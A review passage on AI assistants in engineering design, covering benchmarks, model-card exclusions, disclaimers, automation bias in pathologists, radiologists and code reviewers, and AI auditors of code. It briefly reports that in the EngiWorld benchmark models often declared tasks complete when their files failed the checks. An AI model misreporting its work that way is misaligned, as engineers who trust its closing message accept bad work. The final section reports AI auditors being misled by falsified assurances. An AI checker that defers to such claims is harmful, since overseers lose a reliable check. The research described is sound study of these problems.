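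Luo and colleagues found that the solver's results agreed fairly well with conventional analysis. The median difference in displacement was about 5 to 7 per cent, falling to about 3 per cent at a finer resolution. The differences were considerably larger for some objects with thin walls or small supports.

They had no answer key for the agent's choices, so they asked two panels of language models to grade them. Both panels gave high grades to the supports and loads for 24 of the 50 objects, and to the materials for 19. A choice that didn't get high grades from both panels isn't necessarily wrong, and agreement between the panels was only slight to fair. The grades are therefore weak evidence about the agent, but they show how hard its choices are to test. Using a deterministic solver for the arithmetic doesn't improve those choices.

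*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a different skill, using professional engineering software. The benchmark, dated 12 October, has 1,301 tasks in 26 programs, and seven models were run on 306 of them. Automatic checks examined the files each model produced. The best model scored 44.7 out of 100, and only 3.6 per cent of runs succeeded on tasks that required several programs. Most failed runs either reached the step limit or ended with the model declaring the task complete when its files did not pass the checks. In the second case, an engineer who trusted the model's closing message would have accepted bad work.

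The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Newer ones are available, including the Claude Opus 5.5 that Luo and colleagues used, so the best score today is probably higher. But the task may matter more than the model's age. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, got ten out of ten at GKN, where it had a written procedure, verified tools and a narrow job. The two studies are too different for a strict comparison, but they fit the assurance engineers' argument that no one can usefully certify a model as "good at engineering".

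Existing tests also tend to favour questions with known answers. Autodesk's researchers helped build a 1,451-question test from the rulebook of a student racing competition. Grandi (2025), in *Safer by Design*, reported that the models of the time did worse when they had to combine several rules. *StructureClaw* (2026) goes further by testing whether the files an agent leaves behind form a consistent chain of evidence that can be run again. Still, *Vibe Building* (2026) concludes that evaluation in structural design mostly means checking a known answer, not judging an open design.

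A vendor could build an answer key for code checks on ordinary floor beams, and a firm could reasonably let a tool that passed a test against it do those checks without a full recalculation. Nobody has a comparable answer key for deciding how a new building will carry its loads, so on this view an engineer has to keep making that decision, however good the tool's calculations are.

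## Do users read and understand the declarations?

An engineer can't honour a declaration without knowing that it exists. Engineers must check the beam whether or not they have read the card, so it is still possible to argue that this duty is enough when the card goes unread. Unread declarations are a bigger problem for a vendor who says they protect the public, because a statement nobody reads can only shift blame.

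Declarations can fail in three ways. An engineer who wants a beam checked against code may never see the statement, may misunderstand it, or may understand it and ask the assistant anyway. Each failure needs a different remedy. In an invented example, 100 engineers use the assistant and 10 open its documentation. Six of the 10 understand that it rules out code checks, and 3 of those 6 stop asking for them. Clearer wording could help at most the 4 who opened the documentation but didn't understand it, while a statement on the same screen as the answer could reach the 90 who never opened it. Neither change would do much about the 3 who understood the statement and still asked for code checks.

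None of the studies below measured whether engineers comply with a vendor's out-of-scope declaration. Their subjects were model developers, office analysts, medical students and members of the public, so any conclusion about engineers is an inference from these other groups.

### What the cards contain

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found model cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads, so most people who download a model have a card to read. Liang and colleagues used keywords to identify which sections developers had filled in.

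| Section | All cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly use model cards to describe how they made the model. Among completed limitations sections, 11.6 per cent had a disclaimer such as "not intended for production", which works out at about 2 per cent of all cards. The same calculation gives about 35 of the top 100 cards. Among completed uses sections, 8.1 per cent had a warning about misapplication, including use in high-stakes situations.

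Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) read 378 cards by hand for *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*. Just over half had a heading for intended use, but 31 per cent of the cards had the heading with no text under it. Only one card (0.3 per cent) had a section for caveats and recommendations.

Both counts date from 2022, and neither covers commercial engineering software. But many models at the time came with no stated exclusions for users to follow.

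### What happened to downloads after 42 new cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards affect how much people use a model. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words, and a team member who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for them. The cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the week after. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the uploads, using 92 similar models as controls.

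Downloads of the 16 models rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5 per cent), while their controls showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models rose by 2.2 per cent, against 2.4 per cent for their controls. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't easily explain why the two batches differed.

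Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that users followed the exclusions in the cards. People download a model before they use it, so a download counts the same whether or not they later respect the exclusions. If a card led people to decide against an excluded use, downloads would, if anything, fall. A detailed card also explains what a model does, which could be enough to make more people try it.

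### How developers write the cards

For *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) rated 132 model documents. About a third mentioned out-of-scope uses. Of the 132, 45 linked to an academic paper without summarising its key information, which leaves the user to find any limits in the paper.

The researchers then built DocML, an add-on for the notebook software many data scientists use to write and run code. It displays the standard headings of a model card beside the code and explains each one when the cursor passes over it. It also flags any empty sections before the developer exports the card.

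Sixteen people who had shared models before took part in a test, eight with DocML and eight without. They had about 20 minutes to choose a model and complete its card, then another 20 to build a new model and update the documentation. Three of those with DocML added ethical considerations, such as the model's use of race as an input, and none of those without it did. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that reminding developers while they write can change what they write.

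DocML did not make the cards more accurate. Bhat and colleagues planted three inconsistencies between the card and the code without telling the participants. Nobody fixed all three. The group without DocML fixed 10 of 24 inconsistencies, and the group with it fixed 9 of 24. Participants had little time, as is often the case in real projects. An out-of-scope statement can become inaccurate in the same way if someone updates the tool but not the card.

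### Whether anyone opens them

The engineering regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador expects engineers to review a tool's documentation before using it, but that doesn't show that they do. The closest evidence on readers comes from two rounds of interviews reported in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022). In the first round, every expert doubted that an analyst without specialist training would understand a standard model card or know how to act on it. All of them said the amount of text made the card hard to skim, and six objected to the jargon.

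One expert asked "how many people are going to read through all this in advance" when they are on the job, and noted that some people open documentation only when they run into trouble. That habit works badly for out-of-scope declarations, because an engineer who receives a plausible wrong answer doesn't know that anything is wrong and so has no reason to open the documentation.

The second round involved 20 analysts who used AI models but had no university training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. The researchers showed them a standard card and an interactive one, which let them type in their own sentences and see how the model handled them. Eighteen found the interactive card easier to read and understand. But the researchers had directed the analysts to the cards, so the interviews can't show whether they would have opened one unprompted. A design-software company could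 similarly let engineers test the assistant on a beam it gets wrong, which would probably explain the exclusion better than a sentence could.

Contract terms probably have even fewer readers. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) says it is well known that users tend not to read terms, and that they probably don't read updates either. It adds that privacy policies have become longer and harder to read over more than 20 years. A firm's lawyer may well read the terms before the firm buys a licence, but someone else will use the product.

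People can know that AI makes mistakes without reading a card. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of those who answered a question about checking, about three-quarters said they check its output at least some of the time.

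That could mean checking one answer in ten, and respondents may overstate their good habits. They also often checked by comparing the output with other online resources, which would not reveal a missing buckling check on a particular beam. Still, the survey suggests that most people already believe what is in a general warning. A card is more useful when it lists things they could not have guessed, such as which tasks the vendor never tested.

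### Warnings shown beside the answer

If users don't open the documentation, a vendor can put the warning next to every answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this with 400 people online. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many items were in each of two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had arranged to be wrong about half the time, and could change their answers.

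One group saw a disclaimer under all the advice, reminding them to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". For another group, the researchers highlighted the words for which the model's uncertainty was highest. For a third group, they left out the final answer, so participants had to work it out from the reasoning. The table gives the results for the logic questions when the advice differed from a participant's own answer.

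| Advice shown with | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of correct to wrong advice followed, from 1.17 to 1.62. That improvement had a p-value of 0.04 and was one of 36 such comparisons, so it could be due to chance. People who saw the disclaimer still followed 44 per cent of the wrong advice, and the ratio did not improve significantly on the jar task. None of the changes significantly improved people's final answers on either task.

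Bo and colleagues had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so nobody could really follow the disclaimer's instruction to verify. The disclaimer can only have worked by making people think again, which takes much less effort than fully checking a beam by hand. Each participant saw it only four times, and the researchers warn that users may learn to ignore a fixed message.

The standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes had little effect in one experiment. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases that each fitted two diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT. They changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time with the warning and 15.3 per cent without it.

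The title overstates the result. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of a change. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier experiments, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. An engineer who has found the assistant right forty times in a row relies on it much more, which leaves more for a warning to reduce.

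In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), Spearing, Gile and colleagues put the same warning after a misleading economics article that they credited to ChatGPT. The warning had no significant effect on readers' trust in AI or on how much the article influenced them. Other readers, who first saw a 174-word explanation of why AI gets things wrong, trusted AI less afterwards, but the article influenced them about as much.

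In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 invented medical chats, seven of which had disclaimers. The disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion, but the chats also differed in accuracy and tone, so the study can't isolate the disclaimers' effect. *The Transparency Trap* found no significant effect of where a disclaimer appeared on the page. Its 52 participants rated how much "the disclaimer" had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.26 for a banner at the top and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, which is a good reason to distrust people's reports of how much warnings influence them.

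None of these experiments compared a warning in a separate document with the same warning beside the answer. The nearest thing to a warning read in advance is in *Interacting with fallible AI*, where researchers told participants at the start to stay sceptical and check each piece of advice. This instruction helped in one of four experiments, and performance tended to get slightly worse overall. Moving a declaration from the card to the answer screen would let more engineers see it, but these results give little reason to expect most of them to act on it.

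### Specific warnings and the effort of obeying them

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people handle wrong answers from AI. They concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, although they are among the easiest measures for an organisation to add. More specific information looked more promising. In one experiment they cite, descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. Spearing and colleagues' second experiment is consistent with this, as correcting the misleading article's claims did reduce its influence.

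That favours a warning that names the missing buckling check, though the evidence is limited. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the subject of the AI's answer to see whether people check some subjects more than others, so nobody has shown that people would be more careful with a code check than with a clause lookup.

According to the review, people rely less on wrong answers when the AI cites sources, probably because sources make checking easier. Explanations without sources can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. The assistant's short calculation ending in "compliant" is one such explanation. Clause numbers would help the engineer confirm the checks the assistant did, but wouldn't help them notice a check it left out.

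One group in Bo and colleagues' study saw advice without a final answer, which roughly tests the effect of withholding the assistant's verdict. This group followed much less of the wrong advice on the logic questions. On the jar task, when the researchers counted any move towards the advice as reliance, use of bad advice fell from 85 to 57 per cent, but use of good advice also fell, from 91 to 67 per cent. Relative to their first attempt, the group also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw the answer. An engineering firm might accept these drawbacks when checking a beam, because wrongly calling it compliant is much worse than losing fifteen minutes.

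### Which failures the evidence can tell apart

In most of these experiments the warning was hard to miss, so participants probably saw it even when it had no effect. It is harder to tell whether they misunderstood the warning or understood it and went ahead anyway. A medical student who switched diagnosis despite the warning may have reasonably judged that ChatGPT was right in that case.

Spearing and colleagues came closest to isolating people who know about a problem but don't act on it. Their longer explanation lowered trust in AI but did not significantly weaken the article's influence. Kelley and colleagues also cite a survey of knowledge workers who said they check AI output, but that lack of time limits how critically they can think at work. An engineer with a deadline could fully understand the declaration and still lack the time to think critically about the output.

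Blanchard and colleagues recommend that researchers measure scepticism, checking and reliance separately, and record whether the checking found the error. A design-software company could do part of this by logging who opens the card, asking a sample of engineers what the assistant is not for, and counting how many of those who answer correctly still ask it for code checks. The logs would not show whether those engineers then did the beam calculations by hand, so an engineering firm would have to compare the logs with its own calculation files.

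## Do qualified reviewers catch the tool's errors?

An engineer who has read the declaration and checks the beam properly can still miss what the assistant missed. The ideal experiment would give practising structural engineers a set of designs with known faults, show half of them an AI's verdict first, and count the faults each group missed. The closest experiments used software engineers, who are also professionals reviewing technical work. Researchers can plant faults in a program and know exactly how many there are.

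### Code review that starts from an AI's list

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults, from misleading documentation to errors in logic, in 12 small programs. Twenty-nine developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience completed 72 reviews. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by ChatGPT, and the rest from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers had written the reviews listing every fault themselves but presented them as automatically generated.

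| Starting point | Planted faults in the final review (median) | Issues reported (mean) | Time (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 7.7 | 42 minutes |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 11.8 | 56 minutes |
| Complete review | Usually 100% | 9.6 | 57 minutes |

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42 per cent of the planted faults on average, so the developers who started from them added very little. If they had found the remaining faults at the same rate as the developers working alone, they would have reached about 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50, or 71 per cent. This estimate is rough, because it mixes a mean with a median and the faults ChatGPT missed may be harder to find. Still, the shortfall fits the narrowing that Siddique predicts when the AI goes first. The developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews mostly commented on the same lines it had. Together they covered 371 different lines, while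 the developers working alone covered 484.

One planted fault, which ChatGPT missed, made a program convert numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. ChatGPT added mostly minor issues, and the developers kept 89 per cent of them. A manager who saw nearly 12 issues in the reviews done with ChatGPT and 8 in those done without it could easily conclude that the AI had made reviewing more thorough.

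Developers working alone missed half of the planted faults. An AI that found every fault would have helped them greatly, because they kept what it reported. But the complete reviews contained no false comments, so the experiment can't show whether developers would have rejected any. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and the AI's reviews did not significantly raise developers' confidence. Tufano and colleagues warn that the study, with only 24 reviews in each group, may have been too small to detect some effects. They used GPT-4, and current models would probably find more of the faults.

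*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports that a language model's help had a negative effect when students inspected software requirements for a fixed list of flaws. NVIDIA's AI reviewer does a similar job, but the students were novices and the requirements were simpler than industrial ones. Experienced engineers with their own ways of inspecting might do better.

### Bad advice on storing passwords

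Tufano and colleagues' results mostly concern omission errors. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) studied commission errors in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*. They gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task. Three of the four groups had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had rigged to suggest MD5, an outdated method that is easy to attack. Of the developers who received a notice that the AI's recommendation was insecure, 32 per cent still accepted a weak suggestion, wrongly believing it was secure and often expressing confidence in it.

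The results of a later experiment by an overlapping team were more favourable. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) gave 80 freelancers a similar task with ordinary, unrigged AI tools. They told some to use an AI tool, some to store the passwords securely, some to do both and some to do neither. The security instruction significantly improved the results, and telling people to use AI did not weaken that effect. Participants given both instructions produced more secure code than those who did not use AI.

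The two results are compatible. An assistant that can produce secure code will often do so when asked for security, while a rigged assistant will mislead many people whatever they ask. Yardim and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 47 students and professionals by Perry and colleagues. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it secure. Sceptical participants who wrote precise prompts produced code with fewer vulnerabilities. Similarly, an engineer who asks an assistant to check bending, shear and lateral-torsional buckling is in a better position than one who asks whether the beam is OK.

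Software engineers can also rely on testing to catch errors after review, which structural engineers mostly can't. In interviews for *Controlling Context* (2025), chip and software engineers worried less about AI's accuracy than about other problems. According to the paper, testing and verification catch many errors later, and take up more than half of the development effort in chip design. Structural engineers don't test a floor beam repeatedly before people stand on it. This might make them more careful reviewers than programmers, but it also means that an error they miss is less likely to be found in time.

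### Gears, detectors and hazard lists

There is much less evidence from the design of physical things. In *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025), people designed gear trains with an AI that ranked the options for placing the next part. One participant who knew little about gears planned to trust the AI and take its top choice. An experienced gear designer did the same, and when the AI rated all the options equally, he became frustrated and did not fall back on his own intuition. This is only one example of a skilled designer deferring to the AI.

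*Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026) describes a more successful case, in which a physicist and an AI worked on a detector for a proposed particle collider. The physicist caught an estimate that was wrong by a factor of two, a circular argument and several unsuitable choices of technology. Accounts like this don't provide an error rate, because nobody counted the mistakes the physicist missed.

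Research on hazard analysis has a similar gap. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT for possible causes of hazards in three versions of a simple system and graded its answers. They concluded that large language models may be useful to analysts, but they did not test whether an analyst would notice a bad answer or a missing hazard.

### Twelve ways to over-rely on a test agent

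Much of the review that software engineers do is of tests, and AI agents now write and run those too. In *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026), a test agent is a program that watches for changes in the software, keeps its own testing goals, generates or runs tests and produces evidence about the results. The paper is an argument and reports no experiment. Enoiu lists twelve ways in which an engineer might accept too much:

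- When choosing what to test, the engineer accepts the agent's goal or its testing technique without asking whether another is needed.
- When interpreting a test, the engineer accepts the agent's claim about what it shows, its reason for the test, its evidence or its overall argument.
- When reading results, the engineer trusts a summary of the run or the agent's idea of the correct output.
- Over time, the engineer assumes that other agents did their delegated work, that regenerated tests are as good as the old ones, that updated tests keep their original purpose, or that an agent will ask for help when it needs it.

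Enoiu gives an example from an industrial control system whose requirements have changed. One agent regenerates some tests and delegates the checks on combinations of inputs to another. The second agent reports no failures, but its evidence covers only single interactions. A third agent flags that an important scenario remains untested, but the engineer can't see this from the summary.

"No failures" is true in this example only of the tests the agents ran, just as "compliant" was true only of the beam's bending and shear. The engineer would have to ask which tests those were, and the summary gives no reason to ask. The last item in the list is especially relevant to engineering assistants, since an engineer may assume that buckling is fine if the assistant doesn't mention it.

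Enoiu calls the list a working taxonomy and accepts that claims about over-reliance "remain interpretive" without case studies. Enoiu proposes using software with known, naturally occurring faults to measure how often engineers accept incorrect claims, inspect the evidence and overrule the agent. That would be a better test than the planted faults in most of these experiments, because real faults are not chosen by someone who already knows where they are.

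### Pathologists and the pull of a number

Medicine has better measurements of this. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Twenty-five were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Each judged 20 images alone, then the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a real AI, which was highly accurate on only about half of the images.

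The percentage matters because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to be reliable. Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25 per cent. They recorded automation bias when a pathologist was on the correct side of the threshold when working alone but moved to the wrong side after seeing incorrect AI output.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
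| Average error, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct judgements overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

Wrong AI advice overturned 38 of 560 judgements, or about 7 per cent. Rosbach and colleagues note that this is consistent with earlier medical studies, which found 6 to 11 per cent. The rate must be higher among cases where the pathologist was initially right and the AI was wrong, because the 560 also include every case where the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong.

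When pathologists changed their judgements to agree with the AI, they corrected 29 wrong ones but made 38 correct ones wrong. The AI still improved the average estimate, so a firm that measured only average error would have missed this problem.

Pathologists' estimates vary a good deal, and no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway. Everyone used the AI in the second round, so practice may also explain part of the improvement.

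The study also measured anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have been shown. A statistical model of the final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to the pathologist's original estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. If a pathologist first estimated 20 per cent and the AI estimated 40, the final estimate would be about 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40, or 29 per cent, leaving aside the model's constant and differences between people. That is less than halfway to the AI's estimate but still past the threshold. Anchoring was weaker, but still present, when the AI's advice was poor.

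Engineers are better protected where they can calculate. One who works out that a beam is 5 per cent overstressed, when the assistant gives a lower figure, will look for the mistake rather than average the two. But engineers also estimate some things by judgement, such as how far a connection will let a beam rotate or how heavily a tenant will load a floor. If the assistant has already suggested a value, they could move towards it in the same way. The 7 per cent rate does not carry over to engineering, because it depends on the AI and threshold tested and on a task in which no patient's treatment was at stake.

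### Whether expertise protects

In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), expertise helped radiologists considerably when the tool was wrong, but even the very experienced ones followed it into error more often than not. The 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists alike graded about 80 per cent correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones graded about 20 per cent correctly and the very experienced ones about 46 per cent.

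Later studies mostly point in the same direction. Rosbach and colleagues measured pathologists' reliance on the AI from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its estimate). Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, such as from under 5 years to between 5 and 10. Pathologists with over 15 years' experience therefore scored about 0.18 lower than those with under 5, though only two people were in the least experienced group. *What's the Difference?* (2026), on AI and self-diagnosis, cites a study of clinical decision support in which non-specialists were especially likely to accept wrong recommendations.

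*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) has the most encouraging evidence for engineers. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not, and all four had experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Three studies that did find the bias also had experts doing realistic tasks, but their evidence for it was much weaker. Many of the stronger results came from online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. An engineer sealing a drawing has far more reason to check the tool's output. However, studies of experts tend to be small, and a small study can easily miss a real bias.

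People can also trust an AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. One group followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of cases and the other in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. A sceptical expert may therefore reject good warnings as well as bad ones. The experiment covered only commission errors, so it did not test whether people notice problems the AI fails to mention.

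Reviewers may also lose expertise as they use the tool. Fortune (2025) reported a study of 1,443 colonoscopy patients in which doctors who had been using an AI tool detected potential polyps at a rate of 22.4 per cent once they no longer had it, down from 28.4 per cent. The study did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed. But if engineers' skills decline similarly, a firm can't assume that its experienced reviewers will still be as good after five years of starting from an AI's answer.

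### Deadlines

Time pressure did not change how often the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study gave up a correct judgement. But they relied on the AI more when the countdown was running, with its weight in the model rising from 0.41 to 0.48. The errors they adopted were also larger on average, but that difference could be chance because each group had only 19 cases, and these varied widely.

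Another pathology experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), looked at what happens when the AI repeats an expert's own mistake. According to *What's the Difference?*, the AI's agreement reinforced the mistake, and time pressure weakened this effect. Rosbach and colleagues also cite older experiments, some in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and some in which they relied on it less.

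One possible reason is that people in a great hurry have no time to take in the AI's advice. A timer on each image is also a poor substitute for a deadline at work. Pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting, and engineers from the number of drawings due. They can respond by skipping some checks, which the timer doesn't allow. The experiments therefore neither confirm nor refute the large loss that Siddique's model attributes to a 40 per cent cut in time.

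### Explanations

Vendors often offer explanations to help reviewers. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. According to Liu and Gao's review in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), later research found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

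In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations left people's reliance on the AI roughly unchanged. Showing the AI's level of confidence helped people rely on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. This is useful only if the AI's confidence reflects whether its whole answer is right. An assistant could be justifiably confident about a beam's bending and shear but have left out buckling.

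For the beam, an explanation should help the engineer catch commission errors, because a wrong number in a short calculation is easy to find. It doesn't help the engineer notice a missing check, and may make that harder by adding several correct lines to read.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an AI's advice, usually by having them record their own answer first. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes such steps as an alternative to interface warnings, the most common remedy for developers' over-trust. Liu and Gao report in their review that these steps reduce over-reliance, and Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers finish a manual review before opening the automated one.

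Recording an answer before seeing the AI's advice is not enough by itself. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues did this, and people with no further help still followed more than half of the wrong advice on the logic questions. People's confidence in their answer also matters. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 people had disagreed with an AI. Those with the lowest confidence in their own answer adopted the AI's 81.8 per cent of the time, against 35.9 per cent for those with the highest. An engineer who has done a full calculation will be much harder to talk out of it than one who has glanced at the beam and recorded a guess.

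The remedy also does nothing about mistakes that the reviewer and the tool share. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* describes an earlier study in which almost no physicians revised a wrong diagnosis after an AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. If an engineer forgets buckling and the assistant omits it too, their agreement will feel like an independent check.

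Reviewing before seeing the AI's comments takes as long as a full manual review, plus the time to read the comments afterwards. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers averaged 42 minutes for a manual review and 56 minutes when they started from the AI's review, so they would not have given up any time savings by reviewing first. An engineer using a beam assistant, however, would give up nearly all of the advertised time savings.

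### Independent calculation

The traditional safeguard is a second engineer who works the problem separately, and Tufano and colleagues' results suggest why the work needs to be separate. For one program, three developers working alone raised eight issues in places where the other two had not commented. Three who started from the same AI review raised only three such issues. A firm hires a second reviewer to catch what the first would miss, and the second catches less of it if both start from the same list.

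If two developers each found half of the faults and their misses were unrelated, together they would find 75 per cent, in about 84 minutes of work instead of 42. The true percentage would be lower because some faults are hard for everybody to find. None of these experiments measured how much an independent recalculation helps in structural design, where the second engineer might also be faster with a simple hand method.

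### Planted errors

Planted errors can keep reviewers alert and measure how alert they are. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts flagged 44 per cent of the planted errors (29 per cent of the smallest and 55 per cent of the largest) and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the correct ratings. But they rarely changed their own ratings in response to the AI, even when they seemed to recognise a problem in its output. A firm therefore has to check both whether its engineers noticed an error and what they did about it.

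In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI that drew diagrams and made errors 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the time. People who saw more errors used it less, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. People who use a tool less don't necessarily check it better, and an engineer might respond to planted errors by ignoring the assistant's correct warnings. Lijo adds that planted defects can make reviewers look better than they are, since natural errors may be harder to spot.

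Planting faulty answers takes little of the engineers' time. If one in every 50 answers they check is planted, and each check takes 20 minutes, the planted answers add about 24 seconds per real check. The firm also has to invent good faults and make sure it removes them all afterwards, because a forgotten one could put an undersized beam in a real building.

### Training and accountability

Parasuraman and Manzey's review had already found that neither training nor general instructions prevented automation bias. The best contrary evidence is from Yardim and colleagues' study, in which a one-sentence instruction told developers to make sure they stored the password securely. It worked by naming the thing to get right, and did not mention the AI's weaknesses. A firm could do the same by adding a question to its calculation sheet about how the beam is restrained against buckling. This helps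 only with omissions that somebody has anticipated.

The engineer's duty depends on accountability for the outcome, which is the remedy with the weakest direct evidence. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. If so, a licence should help. But the experts in that comparison also knew more than the online workers, so it can't show how much of the difference came from knowledge and how much from having something to lose. Nobody in the experiments above stood to lose a licence over a wrong answer. If accountability works by getting engineers to check for longer, it also adds review time, and none of these experiments measured how much.

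### A second AI as the checker

If people are unreliable at checking AI, having another AI do it may not help. Students interviewed for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) tried this when stuck on software problems and found that the models "kept giving similar answers".

Liu and Gao tested a more formal arrangement. They asked language models to audit code for security flaws while reading notes from a static-analysis tool, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes were true. The researchers had falsified others in one of two ways:

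- A false assurance claimed that a missing safety check was present.
- A false alarm claimed that an existing safety check was missing.

One model, deepseek-chat, found 75 per cent of the real flaws when it had true notes about them, but 64 per cent when it had false assurances, which gave it a reason not to look. With false alarms, it correctly cleared 79 per cent of the repaired functions, up from 67 per cent with true notes, because the alarms led it to look for the safety check, which it then found.

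Liu and Gao then repeated the test on seven new models. They measured how far false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe", and subtracted how far false alarms moved them towards "vulnerable". The difference would be zero if the models deferred equally to both, but it averaged 16 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 10 to 24. The whole study covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

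This suggests that an AI checking a structural model would be most vulnerable to a note such as "top flange restrained", which states the assumption that makes a buckling check unnecessary. The inference comes from another field, since the models audited isolated functions in C and C++. The seven new models also ran with their reasoning turned off, so the strongest current models might be less easily misled.

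Telling the models to be careful did not reliably fix the problem. Liu and Gao's best instruction, which asked the model to treat assurances as claims to verify, at first raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points, but it failed on new data. A checklist lowered accuracy in a preliminary test on 30 pairs of functions. The model judged 10 pairs correctly without notes and 11 with them, but only 5 or 6 when it had to work through the notes as a list. It was more likely to declare the code safe after finishing the list. Human reviewers can make the same mistake after verifying every item on an AI's list.

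Verifying each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the model which notes had failed, worked better. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on 300 previously unused pairs. The gain for a second model was about half as large and not statistically significant.

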